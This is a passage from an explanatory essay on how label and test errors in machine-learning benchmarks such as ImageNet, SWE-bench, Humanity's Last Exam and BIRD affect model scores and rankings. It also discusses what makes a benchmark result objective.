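To find out how many label errors it would take to change the models' ranking, they removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones in the test. With 2.9% of images mislabelled, ResNet-50 did better than the smaller ResNet-18. At about 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, which are all that most researchers have.

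That reversal is probably exaggerated. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious ImageNet labels, and they counted an image as correctable only if the workers preferred the label ResNet-50 had suggested. Models that resemble ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on these images, and ResNet-50 came second. To support their finding that stronger models repeat more of the annotators' mistakes, the researchers needed a test on images that no such model had chosen.

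### ImageNet, labelled again

In 2026, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague came closer to that test. They relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to evaluate models because the official test labels aren't public. They call the result ReImageNet.

The team trained seven annotators, none specialists in the harder subjects, and divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones so that nobody had to keep the whole list in mind. Before labelling, each annotator looked through the images in a group and wrote definitions to fit them. "Tiger cat", for example, contained striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Most pictures in the category "ear, spike" showed maize. The team preferred renaming a category to throwing out its images.

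In each image, annotators drew a box around every object from the list and labelled it. At first they were supposed to find every visible object, but some were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then limited the task to objects that a person notices immediately. Software suggested boxes and categories, which annotators could accept or ignore. The team also gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and used the disagreements to revise the instructions.

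They then began a second round, using suggestions from language models that can read images. In an earlier trial on difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators, the annotators adopted its answer about half the time. The second round was still unfinished when they published, but they expected only minor changes.

The annotators found no object from any ImageNet category in 1,886 images, or 3.8%. Another 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label. The annotators rejected the original label for 4,150 of the 48,114 images that had at least one valid label. Including the 1,886 images with none, about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

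The researchers scored ten models on the 48,114 images, first by the old labels and then by the new ones. Under the new labels, a model got a point for naming any of the valid categories. The table shows four of the models. The last column covers 2,763 images whose only valid label differs from the old one.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Change | Right where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
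| GPT-5.4, a general language model that can read images | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.1% |
| SigLIP2-g, trained on images paired with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 36.7% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.6% |

EVA-02's score on the old labels is suspiciously high. A model that was always right would miss the 4,150 rejected labels, so it could score at most

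$$\frac{48{,}114 - 4{,}150}{48{,}114} \approx 91.4\%.$$

Even that would take luck, because some images have several valid categories but only one old label, and the model would have to predict that label each time. EVA-02 scored 91.33%, although it is wrong on more than 8% of the images by the new labels.

EVA-02 must have made up the difference by matching wrong labels. It is right about 97% of the time on images whose old label is still considered correct, which accounts for at most 42,570 of its roughly 43,940 matches. The remaining matches, at least 1,370, are with rejected labels, so $m$ is at least 0.33. If we include the images with no valid category, where any label is wrong, $m$ is at least 0.46.

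This also explains why EVA-02 gained almost nothing from the correction. It gained about 1,400 points on images where it had been right and the old label wrong, but lost nearly as many that it had earned by repeating wrong labels. GPT-5.4 had apparently earned fewer points that way. But its right answers on images with rejected labels are too few to account for its whole gain, so at least a quarter of that gain came from the more lenient scoring rule.

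So the pattern that Northcutt and colleagues reported also appears when people review every image. Models trained on ImageNet's labels did worst where those labels were wrong, and EfficientNetV2 fell from third place to fifth among the ten models. But the new test has its own bias, because the annotators saw suggestions from models of the same kinds as SigLIP2-g and GPT-5.4 and may have favoured those suggestions in doubtful cases.

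The researchers acknowledge this risk and several others. All the annotators came from Europe and had to look up unfamiliar objects online, such as the abaya, a loose robe. They also relied on websites to tell similar species apart. If they defined a category wrongly, they will have mislabelled all its images in the same way. They didn't relabel the training images.

The results also depend on what the annotators had to look for. Four earlier efforts found multiple valid labels in 11 to 22% of the images they covered, compared with 33% in ReImageNet. EVA-02 scores 96.3% on the labels that Shankar and colleagues published in 2020 for 20,000 of the images, and 84.7% on those that Tsipras and colleagues published the same year for 10,000. It scores about 91% on both sets of images with ReImageNet's labels, so the gap of nearly twelve points comes almost entirely from differences in the labels.

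### Errors that spread to other benchmarks

Many later benchmarks reuse ImageNet's images or its list of categories. To estimate how many of their labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed and compared the models' shared answer with the label. On ImageNet itself, the shared answer contradicted the new labels about 2 to 5% of the time, depending on the categories. On six derived benchmarks, it contradicted the recorded labels 5 to 15% of the time. The researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels and call their estimate a lower bound.

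This reasoning seems sound for ImageNetV2, whose makers closely copied ImageNet's original procedure. The two models contradicted 11.2% of its labels, compared with 4.7% of ImageNet's, which suggests at least 436 errors among the 6,801 images on which they agreed. The reasoning is weaker for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. All ten models did worse on drawings and toys than on other images in ImageNet, so the two models may share more mistakes on drawings. The estimate of 2,861 wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch could therefore be too high rather than too low.

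### Tests of computer code

Programming benchmarks usually use automated tests instead of ordinary labels to check whether a model's code works. These tests can be wrong, just as labels can, but unlike labels they can also be too easy to pass.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three engineers assigned to each task.

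In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond the described problem. For one task, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, but the description given to the model included only the third.

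The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The true share of flawed tasks may be higher, since the audit skipped the tasks that o3 reliably solved, which is where overly lenient tests would be found.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. Its training data presumably included information about the change. Having seen the solutions raises $m$ in the formula. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

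OpenAI also used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced specific details of some of the original fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead.

It later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed them. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. The groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

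The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 66% that the engineers did not call broken. Overly lenient tests, found in 9.4% of the tasks, explain some of the difference. But even a model that passed all of those tasks and all of the 66% would need about 5 more points from tasks with other flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. It might pass these by guessing what the tests require or by remembering the original fix.

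### Humanity's Last Exam

Errors are also common in a test written by experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of very hard questions on dozens of academic subjects and described each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organisers offered rewards for finding mistakes, removed questions that people had correctly reported, and finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

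The research organisation FutureHouse then checked the chemistry and biology questions against published studies. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers hadn't required a full check of the answers.

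The way the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. They accepted questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and a question with a wrong recorded answer easily meets that condition, even if it isn't hard.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole set. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, so the reviewers could see where the models disagreed with the recorded answer. The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final group chose between them or combined them. The reviewers revised 1,143 questions this way and could not settle the remaining 689.

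Although 73% of the questions were revised, fewer had wrong answers. Many of the revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. We can use the published scores to estimate the share of questions with a changed problem or answer. Only these questions can change a score, so their share of the test is a model's overall gain divided by its gain on them. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which gives 26%. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other six models with published figures.

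A model that is always right would therefore score around 74% on the original test, if it never matched a faulty answer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Either the model is nearly perfect on the sound questions, or it matches a fair number of the disputed answers, or the reviewers rejected too many answers.

The models that Zhai and colleagues tested in early 2026 matched the original answers on only 8 to 20% of the questions that were changed, including those where the reviewers corrected the wording but kept the answer. These rates are well below EVA-02's on ImageNet, which makes sense because Humanity's Last Exam has no training set from which a model could learn the contributors' mistakes. The wrong labels mainly lowered the models' scores. Correcting them raised every model's score by about 8 to 11 points and did not change the ranking.

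Oddly, Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the changed questions correctly after the revision, but by the same arithmetic only about 24% of the others. The changed questions may have been easier, and may have got into the test only because their recorded answers were wrong. The others include the unsettled questions, which Zhai and colleagues left unrevised. These may contain more wrong answers, which would lower the 24% figure. Or the reviewers, who had seen the models' answers, may sometimes have revised questions to agree with them. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

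The benchmark's organisers have continued to revise it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a version updated with feedback from outside experts, as a replacement for the original once leading models reach its "noise ceiling". Another version, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that the testing company now uses HLE-Diamond in its overall index and lists the original among its older tests.

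### Mistakes in the audits

Every estimate of $e$ comes from comparing one set of labels with another, and the second set can also be wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets in which models have to find and mark every object in a picture. Most of the errors were missing labels, so a model that found an unlabelled car lost points for it. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, they counted 60% more objects than the original annotators had.

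How many of the missing labels are errors depends on how an error is defined. KITTI's makers deliberately left some regions out of the scoring, and the new count includes objects in those regions. The missing labels came to 57% of KITTI's original total when Penquitt and colleagues counted every object, but only 2.4% when they counted just the objects at least 40 pixels high whose category was at least 80% certain.

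The researchers also had experts check the new labels. In a sample of KITTI's images, the original annotators had missed 41.5% of the visible objects and the new annotators 11.6%. For some datasets, annotators who saw a suggested category chose it more often than those who saw none, so the researchers had to adjust the results.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated an experiment in which language models judged whether short programs were correct. For one of the benchmarks, the original researchers' code defined the checks on each program's output but never ran them. Farrag reran the programs on stronger tests and excluded those whose labels didn't match the results. Farrag notes that annotation errors have also distorted rankings on tests of writing database queries.

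Some programs that passed this audit were still defective. When models rejected a program that the audit had confirmed as correct, Farrag looked for an input on which it failed, and found defects in 79 such programs. Under the original scoring, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs when they also had to explain and fix the fault. With the final labels, and with repeated programs counted once, the figure was 5.9%. Farrag searched for faults only in programs that at least one model had rejected, so a defective program that all six models accepted would still count as correct.

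## Whether model rankings hold when the dataset is corrected or rebuilt

Wrong labels change scores, but many papers claim only that a new model beats an older one. That claim still holds if a better dataset would rank the two models in the same order. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on this basis.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research, encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. Model accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings do, surprisingly well. Hardt therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

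For some purposes, it is enough to know how models rank, without knowing their exact accuracy. A researcher with a new design wants to know whether it beats the old ones. An engineer with her own collection of photographs wants to know which design to train on them. *Datasets* points out that she can leave much of that search to a leaderboard, as long as the designs that win there also win on her photographs.

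### Kendall's tau

To compare two rankings of the same models, researchers often use Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Five models make ten pairs. If two rankings differ only in that the third and fourth models swap places, nine pairs keep the same order and one reverses, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

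When there are many models, tau can be high even if many pairs swap order. With 103 models there are 5,253 pairs, and a tau of 0.90 means that about 260 of them are ordered differently in the two rankings. Tau also gives a swap between two nearly equal models the same weight as one between the best and the worst.

### ImageNet's test set, built again

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test images for nearly a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set to find out whether the newest models had really improved or had only adapted to those images.

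Recht and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr, the original source of ImageNet's images, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 48 images at a time and selected those that belonged to a given category, under instructions adapted from the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its **selection frequency**. The researchers mixed in some of ImageNet's own test images to measure selection frequencies for those too. For each category, they then drew ten new images whose frequencies matched the originals', and removed wrong ones by hand. The resulting 10,000 images make up ImageNetV2.

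Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Luck in drawing the images could explain only about one point. The new accuracies closely followed a straight line:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2.$$

Two models that scored 75% and 80% on the old images would therefore score about 63% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to about 5.6. If the newest models had mainly adapted to the old test images, their lead over older models should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues say they can't rule out adaptation that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

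The order of the models barely changed. ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th. NASNet rose from fourth to first while PNASNet fell from first to third, but these two had been only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only the selection rule. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

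| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks tested. Yet the relationship between old and new accuracies was linear on all three test sets. *Datasets* argues for sharing test sets because accuracy would vary more between new test sets, even ones made by the same published procedure, than between models.

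When the same workers judged ImageNet's own images, the average selection frequency was 0.71, close to that in the first row of the table. People therefore found the two sets of images about equally easy to recognise, but the models were much less accurate on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributes much of this fall in accuracy to a bias in the matching. The bias arises because judgements from ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency.

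Suppose half of all workers would select a borderline image, and 80% would select a clear one. With ten workers, a borderline image gets exactly eight votes about 4% of the time, and a clear one about 30% of the time. If nine in ten of the Flickr candidates are borderline, then 57% of the candidates with eight votes are borderline. ImageNet's makers had already discarded most such images. If only one in ten of theirs is borderline, then about 2% of those with eight votes are. The Flickr group is therefore harder, even though both groups have the same measured selection frequency.

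If this is right, much of the fall in accuracy came from a harder test, and the models are less fragile than they seemed. The ranking result doesn't depend on this explanation, since every model was evaluated on the same test.

### A dataset designed to differ

Model rankings on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 agree, but this is only a mild test because ImageNetV2 closely copies ImageNet and the models were trained on ImageNet's images. For a harder test, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset that resembles ImageNet in size but little else.

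ImageNot is a dataset built from 1,000 nouns that aren't ImageNet categories, such as "cleats" and "batter". Each noun has 1,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion web images with captions, chosen because their captions were close in meaning to the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked whether the images matched their nouns, so the labels contain many more errors than ImageNet's. A classifier trained to tell whether an image came from ImageNet or ImageNot was right 97% of the time.

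Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs on ImageNot from scratch. Because they knew how the models were expected to rank, they might have kept adjusting a model's settings until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they gave every model the same number of tuning runs and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train at all.

The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies ran from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative improvements were nearly identical. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that research using ImageNot could have led to the same designs, and that measuring progress may not require clean labels. They warn against extending these conclusions to the use of scores as measures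 of what a model can do.

The ImageNot result is strong evidence that the ranking of models on ImageNet doesn't depend on its particular categories, annotators or image source. It is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because the experiment used designs that each marked a notable advance, and most of their scores are far apart. Blurring, cropping or otherwise altering the test images moved ConvNeXt ahead of EfficientNetV2 on both datasets. The experiment also can't include designs that were abandoned because they did badly on ImageNet, some of which might have done well on ImageNot.

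A less extreme rebuild had similar results. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet's categories by searching captions, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new images. They argue that ImageNet's makers had favoured stereotypical images by choosing them for how they looked. Freiesleben and Zezulka count this among the cases where scores dropped sharply but the models' ranking stayed stable.

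### Where the order has changed

An earlier benchmark did mislead researchers about which kind of model was better. *Datasets* recounts that in the 1990s, support vector machines, a rival type of classifier, competed well with neural networks on a small, easy dataset of handwritten digits. This was one reason interest in neural networks declined. Neural networks were clearly superior on ImageNet, which is large and varied, but researchers were slow to recognise this.

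A ranking of models on ImageNet may not hold on other datasets. *LOVM* (2023), a paper on choosing among models trained on images paired with text, tried using ImageNet accuracy to predict how such models would rank on other datasets. This method predicts the same ranking for every dataset, so it missed how the actual ranking changed from one to the next.

Hardt concedes that the stability doesn't extend to the benchmarks now common for language models, which combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to such a benchmark can change which strong model ranks first. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats B on two tasks and loses to B on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two models that finish last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average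 becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B now ranks first.

Hardt also points out that nobody outside the companies that build language models knows what text the models were trained on. A worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared.

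### Two corrections in 2026

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether correcting labels changes model rankings. In one, the correction reshuffled the ranking of 16 programs almost at random, while in the other, the ranking of 103 models stayed mostly the same.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined BIRD, which tests whether AI systems can turn ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The scoring program runs the system's query and checks whether it returns the same result as the annotators' query. Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of a standard subset of 498 questions. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the annotators' query also counts kindergarten.

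They then drew 100 questions at random from a larger set and corrected 48 of them. An AI reviewer flagged possible problems, and human experts made the final decisions. They changed the recorded query in 41 cases and reworded the question in 19. They ran 16 systems, which they call agents, on the original and corrected versions.

| Agent | Place before correction | Place after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
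| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The agents moved five places on average, close to the 5.3 expected from shuffling the 16 names at random. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% for SFT CodeS, which fell from 56% to 52%, to +31% for CHESS, which rose from 62% to 81%. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose by 3%, because other agents gained more.

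The errors hurt some agents much more than others. Annotators had often left out the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a count from including duplicates. CHESS lost points for correctly including it, while SFT CodeS gained points on two of the same questions by leaving it out, as the annotators had.

Jin and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks, which is 0.9 in the five-model example. The coefficient was 0.32 between the model rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions. The rankings on the original 100 questions and the full set of 1,534 agreed well, at 0.85, so the sample doesn't seem unusual.

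The corrected order is also uncertain, because it rests on only 100 questions and depends on what counts as a correction. When people fixed the recorded queries but not the questions, the resulting order had a correlation of just 0.59 with the fully corrected one. The study is good evidence that BIRD's published ranking is unreliable, but weaker evidence that CHESS and GenaSQL are the best agents.

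*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of 10,980 images. Its makers kept images that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, misclassified in all 324 cropped versions. As with Humanity's Last Exam, wrongly labelled items can easily pass such a filter. In the half of the benchmark that came from ImageNet, Guo found that 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers.

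Guo corrected the benchmark by adding the ReImageNet labels to the accepted answers for the ImageNet half. Most of the other images had no such labels, so for those Guo added a category when two AI models agreed that the original label was wrong and chose the same replacement. The best of 103 models rose from 42.2% to 55.5%. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, and no model in the top ten moved by more than one place.

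Yet the same correction reversed a conclusion about robustness. Models that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on hard ones too, so researchers ask whether a model does better on hard images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Guo fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on ImageNet-Hard from accuracy on ImageNet, using 67 models trained in the standard way. A model's *effective robustness* is its actual accuracy on ImageNet-Hard minus its predicted accuracy. For 22 models trained on images paired with text, the average was −3.7 points with the original labels, which is worse than predicted, and +2.1 with the corrected labels, which is better than predicted.

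This is compatible with a tau of 0.90. Most of the 103 models are so far apart that a shift of 5.8 points in one group's average reverses few pairs. But such a shift is large compared with the differences the robustness measure is meant to detect. When Guo ranked the models by effective robustness instead of accuracy, tau between the two versions was only 0.51.

The reversal is less certain than the shift. The average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 on the ImageNet half, which people had corrected, but stayed negative. It rose from +6.5 to +14.7 on the other half, which AI models had corrected. Those AI models chose from categories that a model trained on images and text had helped to propose, which might have favoured similar models. However, leaving out the models that made proposals changed little. The gain on both halves suggests that the original labels disadvantaged this group. Guo's untested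 explanation is that CLIP, a model of the same kind, had selected the images.

### When the order should hold

BIRD's order changed much more than ImageNet-Hard's, although their shares of wrong labels were similar. Jin and colleagues corrected 48% of their questions, and Guo estimates that 36 to 44% of ImageNet-Hard's images have wrong labels. The size of the gaps between models probably matters more than the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard's 103 models ranged from AlexNet to recent ones, whereas BIRD's seventh-placed agent was only six points ahead of SFT CodeS, which came near the bottom after the correction.

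Wrong labels can reverse a ranking more easily when the models' scores are close. If 10% of labels are wrong and one model matches those wrong labels 20 percentage points more often than another, it gains two points on the other model. That is enough to overturn a one-point lead but not a ten-point lead. If 48% of labels are wrong, the same difference in matching adds almost ten points.

Close scores are unreliable even when every label is right. If a share $d$ of the test items divides two models, so that exactly one of them is right, then the standard error of the gap between their scores is at most

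$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items. For two agents divided on 20 of 100 questions, this is about 4.5 points, so a lead of five points could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions and the same share, it is 0.45 points.

For datasets that someone has rebuilt rather than corrected, Recht and colleagues suggest a simple reason why the order might survive. Suppose each image has a single difficulty, the same for all models, and each model has a single skill $s$. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a model's accuracy is

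$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, models with skills of 2 and 1.5 score 92% and 86%. Make the images harder by raising $\mu$ to 0.7, and they score 82% and 71%. Both scores fall a long way, but the more skilled model stays ahead whatever the difficulty.

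Recht and colleagues don't offer this as the true explanation, but it shows that the order of models can change if images that are easy for one kind of model are hard for another. ImageNet-Hard is an extreme case, because its makers chose images that one CLIP model got wrong. That model's last place among the 103 on the original labels is therefore weak evidence about its skill.

Evidence from ImageNet also suggests that model rankings are least reliable among the best models, which is where researchers compete. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared accuracy on the original labels with accuracy on improved ones. The two had a strong linear relationship across the less accurate half of the models, but it weakened among the best. Similarly, Volkov and colleagues' correction moved EfficientNetV2 from third to fifth of ten models.

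### Claims that need more than an order

A bank can use a ranking to choose which model to try on its cheques, but not to decide whether to use the model without human checks, because the best of ten models may still misread too many cheques. A hospital choosing a model to read scans is in the same position. Both need to know the model's error rate on their own data and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

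A claim that models outperform people can fail on a rebuilt dataset even if the models keep the same ranking. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al., 2020) found that people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. A model that beat people by five points on the original images could therefore lose to them by about five points on the new ones.

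The same is true of claims about how much models have improved or how far they fall short. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the label was among a model's five guesses. The best model in Recht and colleagues' study lost six points on ImageNetV2 by that measure, and eleven when only its first guess counted. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that rankings mostly agree across such measures, but finer comparisons depend on which one researchers use.

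Fairness claims often compare how one model treats different groups, which a ranking of models doesn't show. *Datasets* reports that a standard model trained on Adult is right about 85% of the time overall but nearly 93% for women. So few of the women earned more than $50,000 that a model can score well on them by nearly always predicting a low income, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model serves women better.

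## In what sense a benchmark result is objective

Anyone who runs the same model on the same Adult test file should get the same score, 85%. The score is objective in that sense, although it doesn't show how well the model serves women. "Objective" has several meanings, and a result can fit one without fitting the others. The historians Daston and Galison argue in *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) that the modern idea of objectivity mixes components with separate histories, each of which excludes a different kind of subjectivity.

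Four senses matter for a benchmark:

- A result is *repeatable* if anyone who repeats the test gets the same number.
- It is *mechanical* if nobody has to use judgement to score the answers.
- It is *independent of viewpoint* if it would have come out the same with a dataset made by a different group of people.
- It is *valid* if the number measures the ability that the benchmark names.

Suppose five annotators from one town label 1,000 comments as toxic or harmless, and a program counts how often a model agrees with the majority. The resulting score is repeatable and mechanical, but it is independent of viewpoint only if people elsewhere find the same comments toxic. It is valid only if the annotators meant the same thing by "toxic" as the score's users do, and the 1,000 comments resemble the ones those users care about.

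### Repeatable and mechanical

An image classifier gives practically the same answers to the same pictures every time, so its score is easy to repeat. A language model's score is harder to repeat, because its answers can change from run to run, with the wording of the question, and with the tools it may use. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, gave its own model a calculator. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends handling the arithmetic within the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on who set up the test.

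Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about 81% scored at least some answers mechanically, by exact matching, and 41% used only exact matching. But 17% had a language model judge at least some of the answers, and 13% used human ratings.

People wanted to take human judgement out of measurement long before computers. Daston and Galison date this ideal, which they call **mechanical objectivity**, to the middle of the nineteenth century. They studied scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learned what to look for. Earlier atlas makers had chosen or composed a "typical" or "ideal" specimen, and were proud of the judgement this took. Later ones worried that they would draw what they hoped to see, so they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, which weren't subject to human bias or inattention.

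Scientists valued early photographs mainly because the camera seemed to keep people from interfering with the picture. Daston and Galison point out that many paintings looked more like their subjects than photographs did, if only because they had colour. So a mechanical result could be less faithful than one that relied on judgement, and someone still had to choose which specimen to photograph. Benchmark makers face the same trade-off. Machines can easily score multiple-choice questions, but as Bean and colleagues note, these questions rarely resemble the way people use language models. Free-text answers are more realistic, but they are harder and more expensive to score.

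The historian Porter (1996) explains in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* why people accept this drawback. He argues that professions adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders don't trust their judgement. One example is a dam on the Kings River in California, which two US government agencies each wanted to build. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. Each agency calculated the benefits in its own way, and their answers were contradictory. The agencies fought over the dam for more than a decade, and many officials concluded that they needed uniform methods.

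A uniform method can settle such a dispute even if it measures the benefits badly, as long as both sides have to use it. In a summary of *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter describes quantitative objectivity as "in a way a form of standardization". The common task method arose from similar distrust, since it gave sponsors a score they could read without trusting the researchers. Porter also points out that company accounts can follow every rule and still mislead, and that auditors generally keep their own opinion of the firm's health out of the printed statement. A benchmark paper can mislead in the same way if it reports an accurate count of matches but gives no opinion of the labels.

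### Independent of viewpoint

In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (1992), Daston treats freedom from any particular viewpoint as a separate ideal from mechanical objectivity. Benchmarks rarely achieve it, and recruiting more annotators doesn't guarantee it. Högberg and colleagues report that about 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet's pictures. But those workers only confirmed or rejected categories taken from a database of English words, for pictures that search engines had already selected. Having so many workers reduced the effect of individual mistakes, but it didn't give the workers any say in the categories.

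The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes the prospects of a "view from nowhere", a science free of every perspective, as fairly slim. A benchmark result can still be objective in a weaker sense. If annotators in Lagos, Lima and Leeds label the same examples separately and a model gets the same score on all three sets of labels, the result doesn't depend on which of the three groups did the labelling. This would probably happen with handwritten digits, but the scores might well differ for toxic comments.

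### Whether the number measures the ability

Psychologists call the fourth sense **construct validity**. They developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. The evidence for it has to be indirect, and Bean and colleagues list several kinds. The questions should cover all the important parts of the ability. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same ability, and not with tests of different ones. A reading test is probably measuring the wrong thing if its scores correlate more closely with typing speed than with scores on other reading tests. Scores should also predict how people, or models, perform later in real settings.

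*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure, so repeating the test doesn't solve this problem.

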